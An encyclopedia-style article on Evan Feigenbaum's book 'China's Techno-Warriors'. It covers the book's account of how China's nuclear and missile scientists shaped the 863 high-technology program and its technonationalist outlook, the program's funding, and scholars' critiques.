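# Evan Feigenbaum's "China's Techno-Warriors" and China's Strategic Technology Programs

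## The book and the programs it describes

Evan Feigenbaum's *China's Techno-Warriors* is a history of how China's military shaped the country's pursuit of advanced technology, from the founding of the People's Republic in 1949 to the start of the twenty-first century. Stanford University Press published it in March 2003 with the subtitle *National Security and Strategic Competition from the Nuclear to the Information Age*. The book focuses on the scientists, engineers and officials who ran China's nuclear weapons and missile programs, whom Feigenbaum calls "weaponeers". He argues that they also shaped China's approach to civilian high technology, above all through the 863 Program, a national research program that dates from 1986.

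The publisher's summary lists four subjects in the book: Chinese views of technology since 1950, the role of the military in political and economic life, the growth of open and flexible ideas of public management, and the technological side of China's rise. The third refers to how the weaponeers ran their projects under Mao, with looser management than in the rest of the planned economy.

### The author and the two earlier articles

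The book grew out of Feigenbaum's doctoral dissertation in political science, "The military transforms China", which he completed at Stanford University in 1997. During his last three years there, he was a fellow of the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation. According to the U.S. State Department's *Biography of Evan A. Feigenbaum* (2006), he then spent four years at Harvard University, where he lectured on government and directed a project on Asia-Pacific security. In 2001 he joined the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary of State's in-house strategy office, where he was responsible for China and most of East Asia. He still held that post when the book came out. A Chinese edition was published in Taipei in 2006.

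He left the department in 2009 and is now vice president for studies at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, according to its profile, *Evan A. Feigenbaum*. In between, he co-founded MacroPolo, a website on the Chinese economy. *The Deep Roots and Long Branches of Chinese Technonationalism*, an essay he published there in 2017 looking back on the book, remains his most convenient summary of it. The essay also comments on the policies of 2017, so it is not a perfect substitute for the 2003 book.

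Feigenbaum had set out much of the book's argument in two 1999 journal articles, before he entered government. *Soldiers, Weapons and Chinese Development Strategy* (1999), published in *The China Quarterly*, covers the Mao years and the military's place in debates over how China should develop its economy. *Who's Behind China's High-Technology 'Revolution'?* (1999) appeared that summer in *International Security* and responded to more recent events. China and the United States had come close to a confrontation over Taiwan in 1995–96, and American officials were investigating possible Chinese theft of nuclear and satellite technology. Feigenbaum traced how Beijing's view of high technology had developed over time, whereas many observers saw these events as a turning point in it. The article's subtitle, *How Bomb Makers Remade Beijing's Priorities, Policies, and Institutions*, identifies the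 people he thought responsible.

### What the book rests on

China kept its strategic programs secret while it was building them, but from the 1980s Chinese presses published many memoirs, biographies and official histories. Feigenbaum's research relies mainly on these. In the notes to his *China Quarterly* article, for example, he cites the memoirs of Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the weapons programs, and a two-volume official history of defense science and technology published in 1992. He also cites recollections by the designers of the atomic bomb, the nuclear submarine and the first satellite, some of them in military magazines, and a restricted-circulation edition of Mao's manuscripts.

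A weakness of memoirs is that their writers know how events turned out. Feigenbaum could avoid this problem on at least one central point, because he found the argument Nie makes for the strategic programs in his memoirs in a speech Nie gave to military-industry officials in April 1963, when the outcome was still uncertain. Feigenbaum worked from documents that Chinese editors had chosen to print. He could not check them against the original files, because the Communist Party's central archive was closed to foreigners and few other relevant Chinese archives were open.

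Feigenbaum also drew on interviews he conducted in China and elsewhere between 1993 and 2001, which he cites anonymously. The book's bibliography fills 28 pages.

Historians now have more sources than Feigenbaum did. Former employees of the nuclear program have published personal accounts in print and online since the 1990s, according to a notice of physicist Hui Zhang's new history in the Arms Control Association's *September 2026 Books of Note* (2026). Other scholars have used files from the Chinese Foreign Ministry, provincial archives and Russia. The chronology below relies partly on this later work, which fills in events that Feigenbaum had to reconstruct.

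### People and terms

Mao Zedong led the People's Republic from its founding until his death in 1976. Nie Rongzhen (1899–1992), a marshal of the People's Liberation Army and not a scientist, headed the National Defense Science and Technology Commission (NDSTC), which oversaw the strategic weapons programs. The Chinese regard the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen as the father of their strategic missiles. Deng Xiaoping became China's paramount leader in 1978 and turned the country toward economic reform.

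*Strategic weapons* are nuclear warheads and the missiles and submarines that carry them, while *conventional* arms include tanks, artillery and fighter aircraft. The distinction was financial as well as military, because a poor country could not afford to modernize both at once. China ran its early satellites as part of the strategic effort, and the Chinese name for the whole undertaking, "Two Bombs, One Satellite", reflects this. The phrase has since become shorthand for a successful national technology drive. According to *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao 2026), the state has promoted a "Two Bombs, One Satellite" spirit since the late 1990s and held up the weapons scientists as models of patriotism.

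Feigenbaum uses the term *technonationalism* for the outlook he attributes to the weaponeers and, later, to much of the Chinese state. In the 2017 essay, he breaks it into three beliefs: that technology is a source of national power, that it is a field of competition with foreigners, and that China must therefore have the capability at home. A technonationalist can still favor importing technology as a way of learning to do without imports, and China imported a great deal, first from the Soviet Union and later from the West.

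Scholars had already applied the term "technonationalism" to countries other than China by 1999, when Feigenbaum cited Richard Samuels's study of Japan, *Rich Nation, Strong Army*, as one of his points of reference. In *In Asia, Disruptive Technonationalism Returns* (2019), Feigenbaum defined technonationalists, "whatever their nationality", as people who see industry and technology as fundamental to both national security and economic competitiveness. He added that they "take on faith" that economic policy needs a strategic basis.

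*Spin-off* is the civilian use of military technology, as when an alloy developed for a missile casing is later used in industrial machinery. *Spin-on* is the military use of civilian technology, as when weapons designers adopt a chip that a company developed for consumer electronics. Nie promised his colleagues spin-offs, telling them that the materials and precision instruments the strategic programs required would also strengthen conventional arms and civilian industry. This promise was politically useful because the programs were taking resources from both.

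### From the Korean War to the 863 Program

Chinese troops fought American-led forces in Korea from late 1950 until the armistice of 1953. During the war and for several years afterward, the United States repeatedly threatened China with nuclear weapons. Feigenbaum cites the writer John Gittings, who counted seven explicit warnings: two during the Korean War, three over Indochina in 1953–54, and two over islands off the Chinese coast, in 1955 and 1958.

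Mao had called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" in 1946 and had long held that people, not weapons, decide wars. But at a meeting in October 1954, he told military leaders that nuclear arms had transformed strategy and that China understood nothing about them. He wanted the bomb partly because he feared attack, but he also complained at the meeting that the imperialists judged China by whether it had one and bullied it accordingly.

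In January 1955 the Party leadership approved a nuclear weapons program, counting on Soviet help, which was substantial for a few years. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, trace that help through Chinese and Russian archives. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at first agreed to assist only with peaceful nuclear energy. In October 1957, after Mao had backed him in a power struggle in Moscow, he also promised equipment for enriching uranium and a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints.

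On 20 June 1959 Moscow told Beijing that it would not send the model, citing its talks with the United States and Britain on a nuclear test ban. Shen and Xia put more weight on Khrushchev's alarm at China's shelling of the island of Jinmen in 1958, which Mao had ordered without consulting him. The last Soviet nuclear specialists went home in August 1960. China code-named its first bomb 596, after the year and month of the refusal.

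In Feigenbaum's account, Mao and his colleagues concluded from the break with the Soviet Union that China must never again depend on foreigners for key weapons. The archival work supports this, but it also shows that the self-reliance of the 1960s built on Soviet aid, which had already given China the beginnings of a complete nuclear industry. Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal of this aid delayed the bomb without putting it out of reach.

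China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. The date of its first hydrogen bomb test depends on which explosion one counts. On 17 June 1967 Beijing announced a successful hydrogen bomb test over western China, which UPI's *China says it fires H-bomb* (1967) reported as the country's first. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) places the first test on 28 December 1966 and treats the June 1967 explosion as the culmination of the effort. On either date, China went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain or France.

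The satellite took longer. Planners had hoped to launch one before October 1959, but they shelved the project that January and revived it only in 1965. The satellite reached orbit in April 1970 on a DF-4, a long-range missile (National Bureau of Asian Research, 2024), which shows how closely linked the space and weapons programs were.

Work on the bomb continued through the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced industrialization and collective farming. At least 30 million people died in the famine. The Cultural Revolution, the political purge that Mao launched in 1966, reached even the remote nuclear bases. About nine in ten of their senior and mid-level scientists and technicians were caught up in it between 1969 and 1971. After border clashes in 1969, the leadership feared a Soviet nuclear strike, and Mao ordered the army to prepare for a large-scale war.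 Zhao reports that the nuclear program took more than half of China's defense research budget between 1965 and 1979.

From 1978 Deng put economic growth ahead of military spending, and in 1985 he told the armed forces to be patient. The strategic programs also lost their privileged position within the military budget. His government ended work on two types of tactical nuclear warhead and did not fund the country's only intercontinental missile well enough for it to reach the United States reliably.

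In March 1986 four senior scientists wrote to Deng to propose a national high-technology research program. China's Ministry of Science and Technology names them in *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)* as Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun. Deng approved the idea, and the government launched the program that November, in seven fields. The name 863 comes from the year and month of the letter. The program ran for three decades until, at a 2016 press conference, the ministry announced a new National Key R&D Program that absorbed it.

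### The paradox

The book opens with Qian Xuesen telling colleagues in the spring of 1987, about a year after the four scientists wrote their letter, that China must prepare for a century of "intellectual warfare". By then Deng had been cutting back the military for years. Feigenbaum takes the phrase as evidence that a military approach to development had become part of the ideology of China's leaders, their policy choices and the organizations they built to carry those choices out.

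That approach took shape between 1950 and 1969, when China fought the United States in Korea, faced American nuclear threats, lost its Soviet ally and then came to fear a Soviet attack. Its policies and management methods were still in use in 2003, even though those dangers had passed and China was in what Feigenbaum called "perhaps its most benign strategic environment since the 1840s", when Britain defeated it in the First Opium War. He set out to explain why they survived.

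## The book's argument, from the bomb to the 863 Program

Feigenbaum follows the weaponeers through three decades to explain why the military approach survived. In the early 1960s they won a fight over funding by making an argument about technology in general as well as weapons. They ran their projects with methods that most of the planned economy lacked. When Deng took away their privileges, four senior scientists connected to the weapons programs offered him much the same argument, and he approved the 863 Program, which used similar methods for mostly civilian purposes.

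### Nie's case for expensive weapons

Chinese leaders argued about the cost of advanced weapons almost from the founding of the People's Republic. In June 1950 Mao told colleagues to put civilian construction ahead of defense, while in 1955 Marshal Liu Bocheng pleaded for more attention to military spending. In *Soldiers, Weapons and Chinese Development Strategy*, Feigenbaum sees the real turning point as the decision to build missiles and other delivery systems at home, which were harder to make than warheads. A nuclear submarine and its missile, for example, require a compact reactor, special metals, solid rocket fuel and precise guidance. Each new requirement took money from other claimants on the central budget.

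The break with Moscow made China's strategic technology programs more important. In the *Report by Nie Rongzhen to Mao Zedong Regarding Science and Technology (Abridged)* (1960), dated 3 July, Nie complained of a Soviet "stranglehold" on key technical data. Two weeks later, in *Mao Zedong's Talk at the Beidaihe Central Committee Work Conference (Excerpt)* (1960), Mao told the Party leadership that China would have to rely on itself for modern technology.

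The officials who ran China's arms industry were sharply divided over what to build under the policy of self-reliance. One camp wanted conventional weapons and the basic industrial technologies behind them, while the other wanted strategic weapons and breakthroughs close to the world frontier. The case for conventional weapons was easy to make, because the army expected war and needed tanks and aircraft soon, and the country was too poor to feed its people.

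Nie answered that only strategic weapons would make China a truly international power. Feigenbaum considers Nie's second argument more important for later policy, because it justified investment in strategic technologies as well as strategic weapons. Nie said that a Chinese household cannot do without its "seven basic items": fuel, rice, oil, salt, soy sauce, vinegar and tea. Military industry and advanced science, he argued, similarly needed new materials, precision instruments and heavy equipment. Without them China would fail to build missiles and atomic bombs, and would also lack electronic components and precision meters for civilian use.

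Nie based his promise of spin-offs on this reasoning. It implies that the most demanding weapon is the best investment, because building it forces the most suppliers to improve.

Feigenbaum found some evidence of such gains. He cites Chinese accounts of how the strategic programs advanced metallurgy and the chemical industry, and Nie helped set up the government bodies that ran the two fields. This does not show that developing weapons was a cheaper way to improve metals than funding that work directly. Feigenbaum also does not treat Nie as a neutral economist. In the abstract of *Soldiers, Weapons and Chinese Development Strategy*, he writes that military leaders formulated their doctrine "to rationalize expensive, often esoteric strategic weapons efforts". He claims that the doctrine persuaded people and outlasted the circumstances that produced it, which can be true even if Nie exaggerated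 the benefits.

### The Japan report of 1961

The dispute came to a head in the spring and summer of 1961, during the famine. A highly classified report on Japanese technology circulated among Party and military leaders. Feigenbaum tells the story in the book and again in his 2017 essay, where it is his main example of benchmarking, which means choosing investments by comparing China with leading foreign countries.

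The material came from Japan itself. According to the notes to *Soldiers, Weapons and Chinese Development Strategy*, a Japanese research conference on financial affairs, apparently sponsored by a government defense office, met in February 1960 and produced a study of military production from the standpoint of economic policy. Nie's staff passed the study to Mao, but Feigenbaum could not establish whether they sent the full text or a summary.

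Readers in Beijing learned from the report that Japan's technical abilities were growing and that China remained far behind. They also learned that Japan was about to begin a major effort to raise its technical level, with closer attention to the link between advanced technology and defense. On 16 July 1961 Mao wrote comments on the report, firmly supporting efforts to close the gap with Japan. In Feigenbaum's account, the report swung the decision toward strategic weapons and the technologies behind them.

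Mao's reaction to the study of Japanese industrial policy suggests that he saw falling behind a neighbor in technology as a danger in its own right, which is a technonationalist view. Japan had no nuclear weapons and, unlike the United States, had not threatened China with attack. If fear of attack had been the only motive for the strategic programs, the study should have made little difference to them.

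The report's effect is harder to judge. Mao's comments survive in an edition of his manuscripts, so the evidence that he intervened does not depend on anyone's memory. But Feigenbaum relied on Nie's memoirs and a Chinese editor's footnote for the background. Nie was a party to the dispute, and his staff had supplied the report.

The conventional camp was also weak for reasons unrelated to Japan. Technical problems grounded every newly built J-6, China's first supersonic fighter, between 1959 and 1964. The political scientist David Bachman suggested to Feigenbaum that these problems may have made strategic weapons more attractive when China faced new threats in 1962. The report probably helped the strategic weapons camp, which already had much in its favor.

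### How the weaponeers ran their projects

The planned economy gave factories little reason to do research, so a decision by top leaders was not enough to produce a missile. Superiors rewarded managers mostly for output, which was easy to count. Research that might produce results in ten years brought a manager no reward and took workers away from meeting this year's target. In *Soldiers, Weapons and Chinese Development Strategy*, Feigenbaum concludes that only the central leadership was free enough of this pressure to wait for results. He compares the problem to underinvestment in research by companies in market economies, which need a quick return.

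The weaponeers used the NDSTC to get around it. Mao and Premier Zhou Enlai trusted Nie, and the scientists respected him. Feigenbaum credits the weaponeers with mobilizing resources and experts from above, coordinating work across separate bureaucracies through project teams with fewer layers of rank, and benchmarking their goals against foreign countries.

Mobilization was the most conventional of these, since Communist governments were used to concentrating resources on a priority. The weaponeers built specialized test facilities, including pools for submarine research and a shock-wave tube for studying explosions. They drew on military colleges such as the one General Chen Geng founded in Harbin. Feigenbaum argues that these efforts left China with a corps of scientists, technicians and precision workers, a national technical infrastructure, and a changed education system.

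Coordination was more unusual, because Chinese ministries controlled their own institutes and factories and had little incentive to help one another, but a missile or satellite needed many of them at once. The Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications, for example, worked with the army on tracking and controlling satellites. On 25 June 1971 Zhou called in Peng Shilu and Zhao Renkai, the chief designers of the reactor for China's nuclear submarine, for a seminar on a wide range of technical questions. The seminar gave them direct access to a premier who could order a ministry to help them.

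Inside the projects, the weaponeers gave scientists considerable freedom to try new ideas, even when this clashed with Mao's hostility to elites. They also had teams compete with rival designs, including concepts for plutonium. Feigenbaum acknowledges that this competition owed something to the Soviet arms industry.

Chinese planners set the projects' targets by benchmarking against Japan and Britain. This method suits a country that is behind, because others have already shown that the technology can be built, but it is less useful for deciding whether anyone at home needs it.

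David Lampton, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, saw this organizational history as one of the book's main contributions. In jacket comments reproduced on Feigenbaum's page for the book, he called it "a good corrective" to the prevailing view that coordination in Chinese bureaucratic politics was difficult and largely absent. He wrote that the weaponeers had built a system designed to overcome those problems. Scholars were still debating the issue years later. *China's Hybrid Adaptive Bureaucracy* (2016), a study of the 863 Program, begins by noting that most writers portray Chinese agencies either as obedient to central command or as fragmented and constantly bargaining with one another.

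Lampton's point holds for the strategic programs but is harder to apply to the rest of the state. Mao and Zhou gave these programs their personal attention, which no country's leaders can give to every project. The programs show that Chinese agencies could coordinate when the leadership cared enough, but not that they usually did.

### The letter to Deng

Deng's government moved money from the strategic programs to conventional arms and civilian technology, but it adopted the NDSTC's approach to management. Deng also shared much of the weaponeers' outlook. In a story that Feigenbaum repeats, a European scientist asked him why a country as poor as China wanted its own particle collider. Deng replied that without the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and satellites, nobody could call China an influential great power. If it stayed out of such fields, he said, "the gap will only become greater".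 He was defending a basic physics project with an argument similar to the one Nie had made in the early 1960s.

By the mid-1980s Chinese scientists had new foreign programs to worry about. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. West European governments responded in 1985 with Eureka, a program for joint research in civilian high technology. At a symposium in the coastal city of Qinhuangdao that July, Chinese space officials and scientists discussed how to respond to Reagan's plan, according to China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei* (2021).

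The letter to Deng began in February 1986, when Chen Fangyun, a specialist in radio electronics, visited the optical scientist Wang Daheng at home and the two talked through the night. Kankan News, a Shanghai outlet, describes both as founding figures of "Two Bombs, One Satellite". They recruited the nuclear physicist Wang Ganchang and Yang Jiachi, an expert in spaceflight and automatic control. The four proposed that China start at once, with whatever money and people it could spare. They argued that if China waited ten or fifteen years until it was richer, it would miss its chance, and that it could not count on importing technology that was truly new.

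Liu (2019), in *863计划*, gives the letter's title as a proposal on "tracking" the world's strategic high technology, which shows how close the four scientists' thinking was to benchmarking. Wang Daheng drafted the letter, and the four revised it for more than a month before it reached Deng on 3 March. Deng replied two days later that the matter needed a quick decision. Over the next six months the State Council, China's cabinet, held seven meetings on the proposal and consulted more than 200 experts. Some historians therefore give the premier, Zhao Ziyang, much more of the credit than he gets in the story of Deng and the four scientists.

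### Fields and peer review

The government published the outline of the 863 Program on 18 November 1986. It named seven fields: biotechnology, space, information technology, advanced defense technology, automation, energy and new materials. It also set 15 research topics within these fields, which planners hoped to complete in about 15 years. Marine technology became an eighth field in 1996. CERNET's *High and New Technology* (2001), a summary on the website of China's academic computer network, lists lasers where other accounts list advanced defense technology. It also describes the program as China's first medium- and long-term plan to combine military and civilian production.

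Feigenbaum points out that civilian scientists and officials led five of the seven planning groups and the weapons agency led two. The agency's two fields were almost certainly space and lasers. It was by then called the Commission of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense, and had absorbed the NDSTC in 1982. Feigenbaum takes this division of leadership as evidence that the strategic approach to technology had spread from the weapons programs into the civilian state.

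Other details of the launch suggest a civilian emphasis. Deng told officials to combine military and civilian work but to put civilian needs first. Biotechnology headed the list, which surprised the biologists, according to Xinmin Weekly (2019). But Zhu Guangya, a physicist who had helped lead the atomic bomb project, was in overall charge. The weaponeers therefore kept more influence than a count of planning groups would suggest.

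Feigenbaum also traces the program's management to the weapons projects, especially its use of peer review, in which scientists judge one another's proposals. China's Ministry of Science and Technology calls the arrangement an "expert responsibility system". According to the ministry's description for 2001–05, a committee of experts supervised each priority field and assessed its projects. Smaller panels under the committees made technical decisions on particular subjects and managed the research.

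Peer review resembles the freedom Nie had given his scientists, but it was also standard in Western research funding by 1986, so the 863 Program may not have inherited it from the bomb makers. The program's personnel are better evidence for Feigenbaum's case, because veterans of the strategic programs proposed and ran the 863 Program.

### What the program cost

The 863 Program's 10 billion yuan was almost certainly a total for many years, although it is commonly described as funding for 1986 alone, equal to 5 percent of all government spending that year. When officials asked Wang Ganchang how much the scientists needed, he hesitated and then suggested 200 million yuan a year. The leadership instead approved a special fund of 10 billion. Kankan News compares this fund with one year's state expenditure and gets one-twentieth, which is easy to misread as the share of the 1986 budget that the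 program received.

Official statistics rule out the larger claim. *Government Expenditure for Science and Research*, from the National Bureau of Statistics of China, puts all government spending on science at 10.26 billion yuan in 1985 and 12.79 billion in 1989. A program that spent 10 billion yuan in 1986 would have spent about as much as the government spent on all science in 1985.

In early 2001 a science ministry official said the state had actually spent 5.7 billion yuan over 15 years, or about $690 million at the exchange rate of the time, according to CERNET's *High-tech sector to get cash injection* (2001).

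| Figure | Total (yuan) | Average per year (yuan) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Ganchang's suggestion | none given | 200 million | Xinmin Weekly |
| Special fund, if spread over 15 years | 10 billion | about 670 million | Xinmin Weekly |
| Reported spending over the first 15 years | 5.7 billion | 380 million | CERNET |
| Plan for 2001–05 | 15 billion | 3 billion | CERNET |

The gap between 10 billion and 5.7 billion remains unexplained. The lower figure may leave out the two fields under the weapons agency, or the government may never have released the full amount. The program was small by either figure. The lower figure averages 380 million yuan a year, about 3 percent of what the government spent on science in 1989.

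In the book, Feigenbaum calls the 863 Program "China's premier industrial R&D program", but its budget before 2001 was too small to earn it that description. Its importance must have come from the technologies it selected, how it managed them and whom it brought together. Its funding over those 15 years involved some 40,000 scientists, 200 research institutes and 100 colleges and universities.

### "Break with the past"

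Feigenbaum admired what the weaponeers had achieved and judged the 863 Program a success in advancing Chinese capabilities. But he ends the book by arguing that state direction had begun to hold China back. In his view, technonationalist policy obstructed markets and clashed with the country's growing integration into the world economy.

Methods that worked for the bomb could easily fail elsewhere. The bomb had one customer, the state, which knew what it wanted and would pay almost any price, while a consumer electronics maker has to guess what millions of buyers will want next year and sell it at a profit. Feigenbaum had already pointed to an alternative in a note to *Soldiers, Weapons and Chinese Development Strategy*. During the 1990s, small private and mixed-ownership firms, especially in consumer electronics, had become a new source of Chinese innovation. They were as flexible as the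 weapons projects but took no orders from above, and he thought they were closer to American software start-ups.

On page 229, Feigenbaum urges China to "break with the past" and embrace entrepreneurs and globalization, now that "the threats of yesterday have slipped into history". His recommendation depends on judgments about both security and economics. A Chinese leader who still saw serious foreign threats could accept everything Feigenbaum wrote about markets and still keep the state programs.

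CERNET reports that when the science ministry announced its plans for 2001–05, officials promised to open 863 projects to private companies and phase out inefficient bureaucratic administration. But the same plan also raised average state funding for the program roughly eightfold.

In his 2017 essay, Feigenbaum expected the state-led approach to last. He recalled Premier Zhu Rongji's 1999 visit to the northeastern province of Jilin, where local people complained that American seed research was making China's own work uncompetitive. Zhu immediately authorized 500 million yuan for research on genetically modified plants. Feigenbaum still warned that planned innovation suffers from misaligned incentives and poor risk assessment, and he cited Japan, whose industrial policy had not protected its firms from new competitors. But he thought persuading China to give up such policies would be "one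 heck of a slog".

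## How scholars received the book and where they disagree

Reviewers praised the book's research and its choice of subject. *Foreign Affairs* named it one of the ten best books on Asia of 2003 and called it "a masterful review" of military influence on Chinese science and technology. The *China Business Review* found it "exceptionally well written", and John Frankenstein of Columbia University thought it "rich in detail and thought provoking in its conclusions". All three quotations come from the publisher's page for the book.

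Bates Gill, a specialist in Chinese security policy, reviewed the book for *The Journal of Asian Studies* (2004). The publisher quotes his statement that students of Chinese science owe Feigenbaum "a debt of gratitude". It also quotes a review in the *Journal of Interdisciplinary History*. That reviewer noted that Feigenbaum was not the first to study the topic but praised the book's "cogency, empirical support, nuance, and historical sophistication". The reviewer also expected Chinese defense analysts to dispute Feigenbaum's claim that China faced no major external threat. Publishers choose favorable excerpts, so these are a poor guide to what reviewers disliked.

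Richard Suttmeier's *China's Techno-Warriors, Another View* (2004) is a seven-page review essay in *The China Quarterly*, which had published one of Feigenbaum's 1999 articles. Suttmeier is a political scientist at the University of Oregon who had studied Chinese science policy since the 1970s. Feigenbaum does not appear to have published a reply. Other research on Chinese science and industry, some of it older than the book, supports parts of Feigenbaum's argument and weakens others.

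### How orderly the weapons programs were

Memoirs and official histories can make the weaponeers' methods look more coherent than they were. People who helped build a successful bomb have reasons to remember the program as well managed, and state or army presses published their recollections.

This problem affects Feigenbaum's account of management more than his account of the funding dispute. For the dispute, he had records from the time, including Nie's 1963 speech and Mao's 1961 comments on Japan. He also cited sources from outside the strategic programs, such as an official history of the ordnance industry and a biography of Peng Dehuai, the defense minister from 1954 to 1959.

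Feigenbaum's evidence on how the projects ran is weaker. In the notes to *Soldiers, Weapons and Chinese Development Strategy*, his main source for Zhou Enlai's 1971 seminar on the submarine reactor is a 1988 magazine article by Peng Shilu, one of the two designers present. Its title describes Zhou as "a rigorous but kindly great man". The seminar surely took place, but a tribute is poor evidence of how often Zhou held such meetings or whether they solved problems.

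In the same notes, Feigenbaum acknowledges a less orderly history. He cites research by John Lewis and Xue Litai on how control of the submarine program changed hands, and work on China's habit of developing weapons without a strategy for using them. Both points suggest that the coordination he describes was stronger inside projects than above them. Neither refutes him, since a team can be well run even if its superiors have not decided what the weapon is for.

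Later research has found more signs of disorder. The Cultural Revolution's purges at the nuclear bases are hard to reconcile with the freedom that scientists were supposed to enjoy. The weaponeers also had limited say over what they built. In the late 1970s some of them argued against developing a neutron bomb, a warhead that kills mainly by radiation. They thought it unnecessary and feared it would delay more important work on making warheads smaller. They gave in to orders, but showed the sort of flexibility Feigenbaum admired by combining the two lines of research to study the principles that both weapons shared.

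Historians could settle much of this disagreement with the NDSTC's working files, especially those on projects that failed or ran late, and similar files on conventional weapons such as the J-6 fighter. If the conventional projects used the same management methods and still failed, then money and Mao's attention probably explain the bomb program's success better than management does.

### Whether a bomb project can guide an economy

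China's condition after Mao gives a reason to doubt that a bomb project can serve as a model for an economy. By the late 1970s, the country's civilian industry and conventional arms were obsolete. A bomb project has one goal, and a test shows whether the builders have reached it, but an economy has thousands of goals, many of them in conflict.

Nie had said those two areas would benefit from spin-offs. Instead, the strategic programs competed with them for engineers, materials and money. By Zhao's figures, the nuclear program took more than half of the defense research budget, and conventional arms had to share the rest with all other weapons. The Cultural Revolution also contributed to the backwardness by disrupting universities and factories, as did planners who rewarded output over improvement. Any spin-offs were too small to make up for these other problems.

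Japanese electronics companies became world leaders largely by selling radios and televisions to consumers, and Japan's weapons makers could later use the components. This movement of technology from civilian to military use, called spin-on, was the reverse of what Nie had promised. The comparison is awkward for the weaponeers, who had used a Japanese study to argue for strategic weapons while Japan's own firms were advancing through consumer goods.

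Still, Japan had American military protection and access to American technology and markets. China had none of these, so Japan's success does not show that China could have taken the same route in 1961.

By the 1980s China was buying from Japan much of the technology that the spin-offs had not supplied. Naughton and Segal (2001), in *Technology Development in the New Millenium*, describe a government effort to renovate state-owned factories with imported technology through about 3,000 projects, primarily with Japanese firms. Some 1,550 were for machinery, 1,200 for textiles and other light industry, and 296 for converting defense plants.

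Feigenbaum could reply that he never offered the bomb program as a model for the whole economy. The abstract of *Soldiers, Weapons and Chinese Development Strategy* states that military scientists proposed alternatives for "specific critical economic sectors" and that their management methods were absent from most of the state-run economy. On this reading, his argument gives no reason to expect Nie's methods to improve ordinary industries such as textiles.

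This defense is fair, but it narrows the book's argument. Naughton and Segal found that markets spread fastest after 1979 in rural enterprises, farming and petty commerce, where technology was simple and the weaponeers had little to offer. Feigenbaum's book can explain how China chose its high-technology projects without explaining most of the country's growth.

Moving people and methods between the military and civilian sectors has also remained difficult. In *Innovate to Dominate*, Tai Ming Cheung, who studies Chinese defense innovation, examines recent efforts to combine the two sectors. *China is the U.S.'s techno-security bogeyman*, The China Project's review of the book, says Cheung found that people in China typically spend their entire careers within one bureaucratic system and that the country has put little effort into training specialists to work in both. Cheung's evidence comes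 from a later period than Feigenbaum's, but it suggests that the 863 Program, which brought weapons scientists and civilians together, was more an exception than the start of a general pattern.

A good way to test Nie's promise would be to trace particular alloys and instruments from the strategic programs into civilian factories, then compare their cost with the price of a foreign license.

### Where the 863 Program came from

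Veterans of the weapons programs wrote the 1986 letter to Deng, but they could have found much of what they proposed outside those programs, in the 12-year science plan of 1956. That plan was the People's Republic's first long-term program for science. Hundreds of Chinese scientists drew it up with Soviet advisers, and it set 57 main tasks for 1956–67. Besides nuclear energy and rocketry, it singled out computing, semiconductors, automation and electronics for urgent work. The 863 Program closely resembles it, since both listed priority fields in which China had to catch up.

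But Nie was deeply involved in the 12-year plan, so it is not clearly a rival source. He took charge of national science planning soon after the plan was drafted, and from 1958 he headed both the NDSTC and its civilian counterpart, the State Science and Technology Commission. Feigenbaum also dates the military scientists' first proposals for the wider economy to the mid-1950s, the same years as the plan.

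The reforms of the 1980s are better evidence of a civilian source. *China's Long March to Technological Supremacy* (Gewirtz 2019) recounts a 1983 speech by Premier Zhao Ziyang on the "global New Technological Revolution". Zhao cited the American futurist Alvin Toffler, whose book *The Third Wave* predicted an information age. Zhao and Deng sought rapid advances in information technology, automation and bioengineering, which all became fields of the 863 Program.

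Three years later, the four scientists used much the same language. Their letter urged China to join the "new technological revolution", according to RealClearWorld's *China's Green Energy Manhattan Project* (2009). This was already the premier's slogan, so they were writing to a government that accepted part of their case.

RealClearWorld also reports, in a journalist's paraphrase, that the letter blamed decades of militarization for crippling civilian science. Other accounts of the letter emphasize foreign competition and the danger of waiting. If the paraphrase is accurate, the letter would be a remarkable admission from weapons scientists and strong evidence that the strategic programs had harmed the rest of Chinese science.

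Scholars also disagree about the origin of the 863 Program's peer review. Feigenbaum traces it to the weapons projects, whereas Naughton and Segal write that the program introduced peer review to China's technology plans "for the first time". The two claims are compatible if the weaponeers used a looser form of scientific consultation. But a more recent civilian model was also available. In February 1986, a month before the letter, the government founded the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which awards grants by peer review and drew on the American example. A Party decision of March 1985 had already called for research institutes to compete for more of their funding.

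China's foreign contacts were another possible source of ideas. In September 1980 William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, led an American delegation on a tour of China's defense industry. The visit gave Chinese officials one of many outside views of how far behind they were. China and the United States had signed an agreement on scientific cooperation in January 1979, and Chinese delegations and students were going abroad. Civilian ministries learned about foreign technology by negotiating for it. Naughton and Segal describe how the telecommunications ministry sought AT&T and then Nortel as technology partners before settling on the Belgian arm of ITT, another American company.

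Feigenbaum can reply that civilians led most of the program's planning groups, which he takes as a sign that the weaponeers' approach had spread. But civilians would also have led most of the groups if the ideas had been largely civilian from the start.

The weaponeers' reputation probably explains why the letter reached Deng and why he answered in two days, but it explains less about what the program contained. Biotechnology, the first field on the list, did not obviously come from the bomb or missile programs. Minutes of the State Council's seven meetings on the proposal would show who added which field and whether anyone cited the NDSTC as a model.

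### Older roots of technonationalism

Chinese officials treated technology as a source of national power in the nineteenth century, long before the weapons programs. After Britain and France defeated China in two wars between 1839 and 1860, Chinese officials built modern arsenals and shipyards, including the Jiangnan Arsenal in Shanghai in 1865. They wanted to master foreign weapons technology at home to resist foreigners. This aim includes all three beliefs that Feigenbaum uses to define technonationalism. In the 1930s the Nationalist government, which the Communists later overthrew, set up a commission to plan heavy industry with defense in mind.

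Some recent writers stress this longer history. *Technological Progress in Chinese Political Culture* (2025), a paper from an American think tank, draws on generations of Chinese reformers who had to face how far China had fallen behind the West. It presents them as a model for Americans who want their government to promote technology, a purpose that favors a story of continuity.

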